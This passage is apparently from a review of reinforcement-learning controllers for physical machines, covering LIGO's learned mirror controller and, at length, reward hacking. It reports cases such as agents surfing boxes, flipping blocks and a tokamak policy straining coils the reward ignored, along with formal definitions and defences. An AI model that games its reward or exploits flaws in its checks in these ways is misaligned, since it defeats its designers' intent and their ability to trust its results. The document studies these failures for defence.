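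Buchli and colleagues added the high-frequency score to discourage high-frequency signals from the policy. They wanted it to have only a mild effect, so its good threshold is 5 times looser than that of the lower observation filter and 50 times looser than that of the upper one. A policy that issues 256 commands a second can produce signals up to 128 hertz, so the reward code computes the filters at 512 hertz, twice the policy's rate, to cover the whole range. Andric's slides show a simulated result with all three kinds of score, dated September 2022, more than two years before the December run.

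### One second of history and a soft limit

The policy network receives the last 256 readings of the tilt error and of its own commands, which cover one second. Buchli and colleagues found this length by experiment and note that it is ten to a hundred times longer than is usual in robotics. They attribute the need to signal processing. A controller that responds at 2.3 hertz and ignores 10 hertz must tell the two apart, and a few hundredths of a second contain too little of either oscillation for that. To handle the long input with a small network, the team used convolution layers that combine readings at spacings of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 steps. An earlier policy used 128 readings and ordinary layers.

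The network's last operation smoothly limits its output to ±2,700 counts. The simulator clips commands at ±3,000, so the policy can't reach the hard limit. This choice mattered when the team simulated sudden disturbances.

### What the policy gained and what it gave up

In the December test the policy ran the loop alone, and the team compared 750 seconds of its operation with 350 seconds under the linear controller just before. The last two columns apply the December thresholds to the measured averages to show how the reward scores the two results.

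| | Linear | Learned | Score, linear | Score, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command noise, 10–30 Hz | 0.79 counts | 0.025 counts | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Tilt error | 11.3 counts | 33 counts | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Product | | | 0.74 | 0.90 |

These scores are approximate because the reward depends on the filter output at every instant, not on an average, and the calculation assigns all the noise to the lower observation filter. The nearly threefold rise in tilt error lowers the score by 0.02, while the fall in command noise raises it by 0.18. Over this range, one count of command noise changes the score more than 200 times as much as one count of tilt error. Tilt error could have grown to about 100 counts, the specified limit, before it cancelled the gain from lower command noise.

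Physically, this was a worthwhile trade-off. The errors correspond to about 28 and 83 nanoradians. Adding them to the steady offset of 250 raises the bracket in the length formula by about 20%, while the fast factor falls about thirtyfold. The noise this loop adds to the arm length should therefore drop by a factor of about 26. LIGO's summary that the method quieted the mirrors' motion by 30 to 100 times is true only in the observation band, because the mirrors moved more over all frequencies.

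The thresholds do not account for the whole rise in error, however. The simulator leaves out the upper stages of the pendulum, which matter below about 0.1 hertz, and in the December run the real error exceeded the simulated one there. Andric lists a better model at low frequencies as the remedy. The earlier policy, which the team ran in April and August 2024, makes the picture more complicated:

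| | August 2024 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tilt thresholds | 2 and 30 counts, unfiltered error | 20 and 300 counts, error below 3 Hz |
| Input history | 128 readings | 256 readings |
| Time analysed under the policy | 3,300 s | 750 s |
| Command noise, linear to learned | 0.68 to 0.16 counts | 0.79 to 0.025 counts |
| Tilt error, linear to learned | 11.3 to 33.5 counts | 11.3 to 33 counts |

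The team loosened the tilt thresholds tenfold between the two policies. The error on the machine stayed the same, while the command noise fell much further. Because the filter, the network and the history also changed, it is unclear which change brought the improvement. The August policy cut the noise by a factor of 4, short of the team's goal of a tenfold reduction. The hour of testing and the 30- to 100-fold noise reduction came from different policies, though news reports tend to combine them.

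In a test on a Caltech prototype with 40-metre arms, the benefit closely followed what the reward measured. The team controlled a three-mirror cavity and scored slow errors by the angles of the individual mirrors, which are available in the simulator but never given to the policy. They scored fast noise by the sensor signals. The learned controller reduced the slow error in every mirror angle, but not in every sensor channel.

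### A less steady output

The learned controller's output is also less stationary, meaning its noise level fluctuates more over time. Buchli and colleagues measured this with a spectrogram that divides the variation of the noise in each frequency band by its average, scaled so that steady random noise gives 1. Above about 5 hertz, the learned controller's output fluctuated substantially more than the linear controller's. The learned controller's output also stopped being proportional to its input above about 2.5 hertz, as expected from a nonlinear controller.

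Searches for black-hole mergers work best when the noise is steady. Bursts cause false alarms, which force astronomers to demand stronger signals. For now the bursts are weak, and the overall noise is so much lower that the team sees a clear benefit for detection. The bursts might begin to matter if the detector came close to its quantum limit, but nobody can yet estimate by how much. The reward function does little to prevent them, because a burst in the command that stays below the good threshold barely lowers the reward, and no term scores steadiness directly.

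### Linear controllers from convex optimisation

Beating the hand-tuned linear controller does not show that learning was necessary. The supplement to the paper contains a stronger comparison. In convex optimisation, the designer states a goal and limits of a particular mathematical form, and an algorithm finds the best solution of that form with certainty. The team optimised linear filters that compute each command from a fixed number of past readings. The goal was a weighted maximum of the tilt error and the command noise in the observation band, and the limits were:

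- Commands had to stay within an average strength of 3,000 counts.
- The loop had to keep a minimum stability margin.
- The loop gain had to be below 0.1 at 8 hertz and fall with the fourth power of frequency above that.
- The loop had to stay stable when the frequency of the unstable motion shifted by up to 20%, the same range that the policies met in training.

In simulation these controllers performed nearly as well as the learned ones, but the December policy did better than any optimised controller with the same history of 256 readings. The optimised controllers also had help from a second, stabilising controller, while the policy had to keep the mirrors stable on its own. However, the mathematical condition that the team used for the last limit is stricter than necessary, so better linear controllers may exist.

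Buchli and colleagues judged the optimised controllers unfit for the observatory for two reasons. The controllers are themselves unstable, so their output would grow without limit if the feedback were cut, and they reacted very aggressively to a simulated burst close to the frequency of the unstable motion. The learned controller responded mildly, which the team credits to the smooth limit on its output. But it took longer to settle and left a slow oscillation, which Andric considers acceptable as long as the mirror stays within bounds. Andric adds that the optimised controllers were not robust when the mirrors' behaviour changed, and calls them "not yet fit for deployment".

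The team did not run any of the optimised controllers on the detector, so these objections rest on simulation. The comparison suggests that much of the noise reduction comes from stating the goal in frequencies and giving the controller a long history, since a linear method with both performs almost as well as the learned policy. The learned policy also has the advantage of a limited response to shocks, which comes from a function the designers placed at the end of the network.

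The team tested the learned policy's robustness in simulation rather than proving it. They used ground noise up to ten times the nominal level, which is twice the training maximum, as well as sudden steps, impulses and bursts of up to 100 counts. The physical tests Andric lists include switching sensors off and on and banging on the vacuum chamber.

### Since the Science paper

*Science* published a correction to the paper by Buchli and colleagues on 24 October 2025. It restored a reference lost during review, fixed the date of the experiment and removed a duplicated affiliation, but did not change the results.

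Tracey and Buchli (2025) wrote in *Using AI to perceive the universe in greater depth* that applying the method to all of LIGO's mirror loops could help astronomers detect hundreds more events per year. So far the team has tested it on one loop. The published improvement is in the noise that this loop injects, not in the distance at which LIGO can detect a merger. GeekWire reported in September 2025 that the team planned runs of days or weeks at Livingston, then at LIGO's other site in Hanford, Washington, and eventually at a detector in India. Asked whether the controller might misbehave after a year, Rana Adhikari of Caltech called the question legitimate and said the staff monitor classical controllers for the same reason.

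In November 2025, Andric's slides still listed daily operation, the three other hard-motion loops and a measured gain in sensitivity as future work. In *Improving mirror stabilization control of a gravitational wave observatory*, an invited American Physical Society talk that cites the *Science* paper, Buchli described the noisy linear control as "currently operational" and mentioned no new run of the learned controller.

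## How agents exploit rewards and simulators

The LIGO policies that pushed noise into unscored frequencies were a mild case of reward hacking. In other published cases, the behavior that earned the reward was much further from what the designers wanted.

### When a reward can be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare the proxy, which is the reward that the learner maximises, with the true reward, which is what the designer cares about. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of a policy under the two. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

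$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A learner that moves from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises its score and makes the real result worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. If the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, no hacking is possible, because a choice of rooms that earns the robot more reward is never worse for the owner. If the reward counts only the attic, the robot earns more by cleaning the attic than by cleaning both other rooms, even though the owner would rather have the other two cleaned.

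Safe pairs are rare once policies may act partly at random. A policy's return is the reward for each state and action multiplied by how often the policy visits it, so it is linear in the visit counts. Now treat the two reward functions as vectors $R_1$ and $R_2$ with an angle $\theta$ between them, and shift the visit counts slightly in the direction

$$v = \frac{R_1}{|R_1|} - \frac{R_2}{|R_2|}$$

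The first return changes by $|R_1|(1-\cos\theta)$ per unit of shift and the second by $-|R_2|(1-\cos\theta)$, so one rises while the other falls unless the vectors point the same way. Only the parts of the vectors along which policies can differ matter. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in a system with finitely many states and actions, a pair of rewards is unhackable over all such policies only if the two rewards rank the policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return.

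By this standard almost every hand-written reward is hackable. Two versions of the same tokamak reward with different margins would normally form a hackable pair. A reward can therefore be hackable even if training never finds the gap or the result is acceptable. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider this definition too strict. In theirs, the proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and hacking occurs if the best policy for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this less strict version. If a machine already has a classical controller, that controller is the obvious reference policy.

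An agent can exploit a flaw in the reward or in the simulator. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour and sorts the hacks this way. When the reward is flawed, the agent stays within the rules of its world but misses the intended goal. When the simulator is flawed, the reward may be reasonable, but the agent gets it through a bug or a missing constraint. The usual fix is a new reward in the first case and a repaired simulator in the second. Dharna and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is fuzzy, since the reward and the simulator define the task together.

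### Less drag, more lift

A cylinder in a stream sheds vortices from alternating sides, which adds to its drag. In 2019 Jean Rabault and colleagues trained a policy to weaken the shedding with two small jets on the cylinder's sides. *A review on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Mechanics* (2019) calls this the first use of deep reinforcement learning for active flow control in a simple fluid simulation. The jets typically needed only 0.6% of the mass flow that hits the cylinder.

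Rabault and Kuhnle (2019), in *Accelerating Deep Reinforcement Learning strategies of Flow Control through a multi-environment approach*, write the reward as

$$r = \langle D \rangle_S - \left|\langle L \rangle_S\right|$$

Here $D$ is the drag, which their code counts as a negative number, $L$ is the lift (the force across the stream), and the brackets are averages over one action, about a tenth of a shedding cycle. The goal is low drag, but the reward also includes a lift term because training without it can produce a policy that blows steadily to one side. This bends the wake and reduces the drag, but it also puts a large sideways force on the cylinder, which a plot of the drag alone would not show.

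The team closed two other gaps in the set-up. The flows of the two jets must add up to zero, so the policy can't gain by injecting extra fluid to propel the cylinder. The simulator also moves each jet only a tenth of the remaining way towards the commanded flow at every time step, because a sudden jump would mean infinite acceleration of the fluid. With 50 time steps between commands, the jet still gets 99.5% of the way to the commanded flow.

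*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Active Flow Control around a Circular Cylinder* (2020), which uses electrical actuators instead of jets, and *Active Control of Flow over Rotating Cylinder by Multiple Jets* (2023) both adopt the lift penalty from earlier work to stop the network from "cheating". Teams that know about the exploit still have to choose how heavily to penalise lift. *Deep reinforcement learning-based active flow control of an elliptical cylinder* (2024) lists weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 1 in previous studies. Suppose a policy change lowers the drag coefficient by 0.15 and raises the lift coefficient by 1. With a weight of 0.1 the reward rises by 0.05, with 0.2 it falls by 0.05, and with 1 it falls by 0.85. Whoever sets the weight has to know how much sideways force the structure can take, because that determines whether the change counts as cheating.

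### Simulated robots

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a block-stacking case from 2017 in which the reward depended on the height of the block's bottom face. An agent can collect this reward by flipping the block over, because the face that was at the bottom is then one block's height above the table, just as it would be if the block sat on top of another. A reward that also scored the block's orientation, or its position relative to the lower block, would distinguish flipping from stacking.

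For walking robots, the usual reward is forward speed minus a penalty for effort, and a run ends when the torso drops below a set height. In an account included by Dharna and colleagues, Batra and colleagues removed this stopping rule on purpose. They were using a search method that collects many different gaits and sorts them by how much of the time each foot touches the ground, and they had assumed that values near zero were impossible. The simulated humanoid immediately dropped to the ground and pushed itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the floor. The researchers noticed because this filled a category they had expected to stay empty. The stopping rule was meant mainly to save computing time and stabilize learning, but it had also helped define what counted as walking.

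Other exploits rely on how a simulator computes contact. Baker and colleagues (2020) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, a physics simulator common in robotics research, rewarding one team for hiding and the other for finding. Agents could apply a force to themselves even when they weren't standing on the ground, so the seekers climbed onto boxes and "surfed" them to the hiders' shelter. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that made it pass through the wall and disappear. In a 2021 study, a simulated runner called Half-Cheetah learned to cartwheel, which was so much faster than its earlier gaits that it broke the simulator, according to Skalse and colleagues.

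### A tokamak policy that worked too well

The collection by Dharna and colleagues contains one case of plasma control, quoted from a 2023 interview with Martin Riedmiller, a leader of the 2022 project on TCV. An early policy held the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists at EPFL had thought impossible. It used coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The reward did not reflect this strain, but the EPFL staff recognised the problem because they knew the machine. They asked the team not to use the policy again because they feared it would break something. The team then retrained the policy without those coils.

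The same behaviour may be the reason for TCV's ohmic-coil term, although Tracey and colleagues say they fixed the problem by adding that term rather than by removing coils. In a milder example, the simulated EAST policy departed from the operator's waveform to collect its extra point sooner.

Unlike the box-surfing agents, the TCV policy worked on the real machine. The cases so far, along with two more from Dharna and colleagues, divide as follows.

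| Exploit | Flaw | On real hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Surfing on a box, pushing a ramp through a wall | Contact and force rules in the simulator | Fails |
| Cartwheel that breaks the simulator | Simulator driven beyond its valid range | Fails at those speeds |
| Moving so that monsters in a learned copy of the game Doom never fire | Errors in the learned model | Fails in the real game |
| Blowing to one side to cut drag | Lift missing from the reward | Should work, with a large side load |
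| Flipping a block | Reward reads only one height | Works |
| Holding a plasma with the wrong coils | Mechanical strain missing from the reward | Worked |
| Circuit that receives radio waves when it should generate a signal | Test too short and too lenient | Happened on hardware |

A better simulator or domain randomisation helps against the first three but not the next three. It could make those more reliable, because the policy's exploit then transfers better to the machine.

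The Doom case matters for machines whose controllers train inside a model learned from data, as HL-3's does. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) found that their agent sought out situations in which the learned model was wrong, usually because it had little training data for them. The agent also had access to the model's internal state, which made those situations easier to find.

Training on the physical machine would not prevent such exploits either. In 2002 Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to configure a real circuit board to produce a steady 25-kilohertz signal. The best circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency was unstable. The circuit was a radio that amplified emissions from nearby computers, which were steady enough to score well during each 2-millisecond test.

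### Few cases from machines

Of the 26 accounts, 12 come from games, 8 from systems that generate text, code or images, and 3 from robot tasks. The other three concern the tokamak, the radio circuit and a program that designs quantum optics experiments. Only the tokamak is a working machine under a learned controller, and the collection includes no account of a controller for an accelerator, a laser or a chemical plant.

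These numbers are weak evidence of how often such exploits occur on physical apparatus. Researchers train far more agents in games, which are easier to run, and collections of surprising stories favour striking examples. It is also easy to recognise a boat going in circles as a failure, but recognising a problematic coil current takes a structural engineer. Dharna and colleagues point out that such accounts mostly circulate informally, and 16 of their 26 had not been written up before. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues had already warned that reward hacks can go unnoticed inside larger systems and can take substantial engineering to remove.

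Some reward terms may also be responses to exploits that were never reported. The ohmic-coil term on TCV and the high-frequency score at LIGO exist because earlier policies misbehaved. The HL-3 penalty for coil currents that repeatedly cross zero and the EAST rule against returning to the wall may have the same origin, or careful designers may have written them in advance. The finished formulas don't show which. So there are very probably more cases than the literature reports, but nobody can estimate the number from what is published. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues in which training led to reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings, but that figure doesn't help with an estimate because the researchers wrote the flawed rewards on purpose.

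### Inspect, patch, retrain

Designers usually deal with reward hacking in a loop. They train a policy, inspect its behaviour, add a reward term, a limit or a termination condition, and train again. The learning curve is a poor guide to whether the policy is hacking the reward. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed, while the proxy kept rising. In every case above where the record shows how people noticed the hacking, they did so through something the reward did not measure, such as an oscilloscope trace or the engineers' knowledge of the machine. This is a reason to keep some measurements, such as coil forces or noise spectra, out of the reward and use them only for checking.

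Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, document the whole loop with numbers. They wanted to find flaws in the collision avoidance of a mobile factory robot, so they trained a simulated worker to get hit by it. At each step the worker received

$$r = \begin{cases} 100\left(1 + \dfrac{v_H\, v_R}{v_{\max,H}\, v_{\max,R}}\right) & \text{in a collision} \\[2ex] e^{-d} & \text{if the robot is moving, without contact} \\[0.5ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

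where $v_H$ and $v_R$ are the speeds of the worker and the robot and $d$ is the distance between them. The second line is meant to guide the worker towards the robot. But the robot also had a laser scanner that stopped it when someone came close. The worker learned to step in front of the robot, trigger the stop, step back so that the robot started again, and repeat this until time ran out. At 1.25 metres, the edge of the smaller scanner field, each step earns 0.29, so about 350 such steps are worth as much as the mildest collision (before discounting), and a serious collision ends the run.

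The team noticed partly because the behaviour sometimes stalled the simulations. They first added a termination condition that ended a run if the worker stayed in the scanner field for a long time without a collision. This reduced the problem but did not remove it. They then changed the reward so that the worker received only the highest value of the run, given at the end. Repeating a near miss no longer increased the reward, and they found no more hacking. The average computing time over nine set-ups fell from about 57 to 34 hours. The trained worker caused more collisions than random behaviour in 24 of 27 comparisons, up from 19.

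The termination condition failed because it targeted only one form of the behaviour and left the incentive to collect small rewards in place. The new reward removed that incentive, which was possible because the team cared only about the worst moment of a run. The same change would not suit a plasma controller, which has to perform well at every moment.

After researchers fixed one exploit in the hide-and-seek environment, the agents found another. The first version had no boundary around the playing field, and the hiders ran away indefinitely, holding a wall behind them to block the seekers' view. The researchers added walls around the field and a penalty for leaving it. The agents' play then became more inventive, and they later learned box surfing.

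Repairs also have side effects. A new reward term needs a weight, which sets how much of one term the policy can trade for another, as with lift and drag. Under a smooth minimum, a new term that scores badly can also give the policy an incentive to do slightly worse on the others. A new termination condition can give it an incentive to end a run early, as a plain height penalty would have done on EXL-50U.

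The theorem of Skalse and colleagues gives the general reason. A repaired reward is still a proxy, and it can still be hacked unless it ranks every policy correctly. A reward that has caused no trouble so far may also fail with a better learner. The Half-Cheetah cartwheel was always possible, but earlier training had not found it. A team that upgrades its training software therefore has to inspect the policies again, even if it does not change the reward.

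In 2016, Amodei and colleagues suggested several general defences, including capping the reward and combining several rewards, for instance by taking their minimum. Tokamak rewards use both, since each term is capped at 1 and the terms are often combined with a smooth minimum. A cap removes the extra reward for absurd speeds like the cartwheel's, but it would not have stopped the TCV policy from using the wrong coils, because no reward term depended on the strain.

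### Screening the training data

Opryshko and colleagues tested a defence that leaves the reward alone and filters what the agent learns from. Their method, Modification-Considering Value Learning, trains an additional network, the reward model, to predict the reward for each state and action. It starts from data that contain no hacks. Then, for each new experience:

1. If the observed reward is close to the prediction, the agent learns from the experience as usual.
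2. If not, the program makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of updates, one with the new experience and one without it.
3. It runs both copies in a simulator and scores them with the reward model and the critic as they currently stand, ignoring the rewards that the simulator hands out.
4. It keeps the experience if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other. Otherwise it discards the experience and restarts the run.

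If these scores are always within $\varepsilon$ of the true return, the copy trained with an accepted experience is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the other.

The team planted a fault in each of three standard MuJoCo tasks. Two imitate a failing sensor, and the third imitates a button the robot can hold down to raise its own reward.

| Task | When the fault pays out | Bonus | Training time, without and with screening |
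|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher: an arm moves its tip to a target | The tip stays in a small fixed region for 15 steps | 50, once | 75 and 135 minutes |
| Ant: a legged robot runs forward | Contact force above 400 and speed above 3.5 | 10 times the contact force, so more than 4,000 per step | 68 and 206 minutes |
| HalfCheetah: a runner moves forward | Front tip below −0.23 and speed above 6 | 1 per millimetre below zero, so more than 230 per step | 65 and 272 minutes |

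Each method had ten runs per task. The ordinary learner pursued the bonuses. With screening, the agent's score excluding the bonus was comparable to that of an agent trained on the true reward, although its average on HalfCheetah was slightly lower, within the uncertainty. Data from random behaviour were enough to start the reward model, because random movements rarely trigger the faults. A policy that stopped learning after this initial phase did much worse, so the screening lets useful experience through.

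A simpler method without screening did nearly as well on these tasks. The team froze the reward model after the initial phase and trained the agent on its predictions. This matched the agent trained on the true reward in all three MuJoCo tasks and in two of the four small grid worlds. It was somewhat less reliable than the method with screening. On HalfCheetah, three of its ten runs ended below the worst run of the agent trained on the true reward, compared with one run with screening. In one Ant run, the policy exploited errors in the frozen reward model. For physical control, the experiments show that a learned reward model helps, but there is little evidence that screening adds much.

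Opryshko and colleagues also examined Laidlaw and colleagues' proposal to penalise a policy for behaving differently from a trusted one. They asked whether any penalty strength would rank the truly best policy above both the hacking policy and the trusted one. In one grid world, none did in any of ten runs. In the other three, the share of runs in which some strength worked ranged from none to all, depending on the task and how they measured the difference in behaviour. A penalty strong enough to prevent the hack often prevented the improvement as well. The same problem could arise for a learned controller that has to stay close to a classical one.

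The screening method can miss behaviour that the reward model already values, and this weakness matters more for apparatus. It catches the planted faults because they make the reward jump far above the prediction. A jet that blows to one side causes no such jump, because it lowers the drag and the reward model has learned that low drag earns a high reward. Opryshko and colleagues make the same point about a well-known boat-racing game, where the check does not flag the agent for circling to collect bonus points if the reward model already values that behaviour. By the same reasoning, the check would probably have missed the TCV policy that strained the machine.

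The check would also take too long with a slow simulator. With the grid-world settings, each check runs both copies 20 times for 30 steps, or 1,200 steps in all. At the TCV simulator's 2 seconds per step, that would take 40 minutes, and each run would cover only 3 milliseconds of plasma. A learned model could replace the simulator, but the team has tried that in only one grid world.

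## How much trial and error goes into a reward, and how much can be automated

Every repair to a reward requires another training run, and a published controller is the last of an unknown number. The choices in a finished design can be counted, and the table does this for six controllers. The sixth controls the water level in a simulated nuclear power plant and comes from *Automated Reward Shaping via Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Pressurizer Level Control* (Seoung and Lee, 2026).

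| Controller | Reward terms | Hand-set numbers in the reward | Policy inputs | Rules that end a run early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCV, holding a plasma | 4 | up to 13 | 92 measurements plus targets | – |
| DIII-D, 2026 policy | 2 | 5 | 146 | at least 1 |
| EAST ramp-up, simulated | 11 | 17 | 109 | 10 |
| EXL-50U, height | 1 | 0 | – | 1 |
| LIGO, December 2024 | 4 | 22 | 512 | – |
| Power-plant water level, simulated | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

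The count for TCV assumes two thresholds and a weight for each term, plus the combiner's parameter. Ten of the 17 numbers for EAST are margins, and its stopping rules contain nine more numbers. Fourteen of the 22 numbers for LIGO are filter frequencies. The count of zero for EXL-50U excludes the discount factor, which the reward depends on and someone had to set.

Such counts are a poor guide to effort, because a team can copy a threshold from an earlier paper in a minute or search for it for months. Papers seldom report discarded rewards, failed training runs or hours worked. The LIGO team was still changing its thresholds about two years after it had a simulated result with all three kinds of score. Adishchev and colleagues mention many versions of their EAST controller but don't give a number. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) say in *HARBOR* that a new robot-learning set-up takes days to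 weeks of work, but this is a general remark, not a measurement.

### What practitioners do

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners from two large companies and two American universities. All had designed a reward function in the past year, and 22 said they had refined the latest one by trial and error. Fifteen had drawn on a reward that someone else had written. Thirteen had changed the reward because learning had stalled and seven to close a loophole, so revisions more often aimed to help learning than to correct the goal. The sample is small, but the result agrees with *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021), which found that all eight teams that explained their method had written a weighted sum and then adjusted it until the policy was satisfactory.

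Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people, most of them doctoral students with experience in the field, design a reward. Each had an hour to train an agent in a small grid world, where the aim is to be hungry for as few of 200 steps as possible. The agent can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty, and after drinking it has a 10% chance per step of becoming thirsty again. Participants chose the learning algorithm, its settings and a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

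Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the submitted rewards had a best policy that solved the task, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. The usual mistake was to rank the four states by desirability and forget that rewards add up over time. One participant gave 1 for neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and −1 for both. An agent that stays at the water collects 0.3 at every step. If the food is nine steps away, even a lucky trip, with nine steps there, ten steps of eating and nine thirsty steps back, earns only about 3.7 in 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, so the best policy is to keep drinking and never eat.

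The EAST team's bonus for leaving the wall addresses the same problem. In the grid world, 97% of participants shaped their rewards, although every algorithm available to them could learn from a plain reward of 1 for each step without hunger.

### A reward tuned to one learner

Tuning by trial and error can fit a reward to the learning algorithm as well as to the task. Booth and colleagues call a reward overfit to a learning set-up if some other reward does worse in that set-up but better across a wider range of them. To see how common this is, they trained agents with 5,196 rewards in the grid world, ranked the rewards by how long the agents went without hunger, then changed one setting and ranked them again. They also compared rankings across algorithms, using 107 rewards that the participants had written. The correlation between two rankings is 1 if they agree perfectly and near 0 if they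 are unrelated.

| What changed | Rewards | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Algorithm, PPO to DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |

A reward that worked well in one set-up was hardly more likely than any other to work well in another. For example, one reward produced about 94,000 steps without hunger over 2,000 runs with a discount factor of 0.8, but about 13,000 with 0.99.

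Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants (68%) overfit their rewards, but their criterion for overfitting was easy to meet. They retrained every reward a participant had tried with three standard algorithms, and counted the final choice as overfit if any discarded reward clearly beat it under any of the three. With about four rewards and three algorithms per person, there were many chances for a discarded reward to do better.

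A reward that suits only one learning algorithm does little harm when a team puts a single policy on a single machine, but it becomes a problem when the team upgrades its training software or compares algorithms. If the DIII-D team tuned its reward with the newer of its two algorithms, for example, the reward could account for part of the older one's larger error. Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one that states the problem and one that is tuned to help the algorithm learn.

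### Faults in published driving rewards

Knox and colleagues examined 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied ten of them in detail. One of their checks compares a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway through its trip. Everyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards that allowed the comparison gave the crash a higher total.

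A second check asks how much risk a reward accepts. If $G$ is the total reward of a trip, driving and staying parked are equally good when the chance $p$ of arriving safely satisfies

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

$p$ determines the number of kilometres per crash above which the reward favours driving over staying parked. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would favour driving for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as the team estimates a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American does. These calculations leave out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game.

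The same check applies to physical apparatus. The EAST bonus implies a break-even chance of about 47%, which is also a risk tolerance, although nobody set it as one. An operator who knew the consequences of losing a plasma could instead choose an acceptable chance of failure and calculate the bonus from it.

Of the 19 papers, 13 rewarded ways of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, as well as results. None of the eight that Knox and colleagues studied closely kept this shaping separate from the actual objective. Only one of the ten gave its reward, discount factor, stopping rules and time step in full, and the team got the rest from the authors. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no general method for validating driving rewards other than these checks, and described them as hard to apply by hand in complex traffic.

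### Language models that write the reward

If designing a reward consists mostly of trying, watching and revising, a program can do much of it. Eureka, which Ma and colleagues published in 2023, set the pattern:

1. A person supplies a simulator, a description of the task and a measure of success.
2. A language model writes several reward functions as code, 16 per round in Eureka.
3. The program trains a policy with each of them.
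4. It keeps the best and gives the language model statistics on how each reward term developed during training.
5. The language model revises the code, and the next round begins.

According to the survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of tasks across 29 simulated environments. Leaving out the training statistics lowered Eureka's average score by 28.6% on one set of tasks.

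Many variants followed. The survey reports that Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026) re-ran six published methods with equal budgets and found that most differences between them were within the uncertainty. Four of 30 design choices clearly helped, including selecting rewards by task success and summarising the feedback. They also found reward hacking. In simulated humanoid walking and crawling, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and both human raters judged all nine unnatural.

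The main advance since Eureka is that programs now analyse videos of the trained behaviour. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5 to split the instruction into subtasks, inspect videos of each policy, score every subtask and rewrite the reward accordingly. In four humanoid tasks, this method and Eureka succeeded about equally often. But a Eureka policy threw a package that it should have pushed gently, and the training statistics did not reveal this. A separate model rated how well the behaviour matched the instructions at 0.70 out of 1 for the new method and 0.47 for Eureka.

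The method in *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) stores every reward in a tree with its policy, video findings and result, so that the search can return to an earlier reward when a revision makes things worse. Across seven simulated tasks, its average video rating was 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.56 for the best-rated of five older methods. Such ratings can mislead. That older method's four-legged robot was rated 4.61 for trotting, but scored only 9.8% on a measure computed from the simulator, which combines survival, speed, leg coordination and smoothness. The robot could have trotted properly at the wrong speed, which is hard to judge from a video. People who compared the behaviours preferred the new method's in only 51 to 63% of pairs.

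These searches rely on fast simulators. A standard search in the comparison by Bhamidipaty and colleagues trains 40 policies, in five rounds of eight. The TCV team needed 10 hours to train each policy with episode chunking, so 40 policies would occupy its 1,000 simulators for 400 hours, or nearly 17 days.

A program can also tune only the shaping and leave the objective unchanged. Seoung and Lee wrote a task reward for the power plant's water level by hand and added potential-based shaping. A second learner adjusted seven numbers in the potential every ten runs, and each experiment took about 10,000 runs. When the level had to fall from about 70% to 50%, weighting undershoot ten times as heavily as tracking error cut the final squared error from 303.5 to 266.8 and nearly eliminated undershoot. When the level had to rise, less undershoot came with a larger error. All eight experiments used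 the tuned shaping, so they do not show how much the tuning contributed.

### Automated rewards on real robots

In 2024 Ma and colleagues extended the loop to physical robots with DrEureka, which also chooses the ranges for domain randomisation. Li, Luo and colleagues report the speeds that a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, reached with the resulting policies. The robot did not walk at all when trained with a reward that Eureka had found in simulation alone, with no safety instruction to the language model. With DrEureka's reward, it reached 1.21 metres per second without randomisation and up to 1.83 with it, compared with 1.32 for the human design. The safety instruction matters because a policy can score higher in simulation by overworking the motors.

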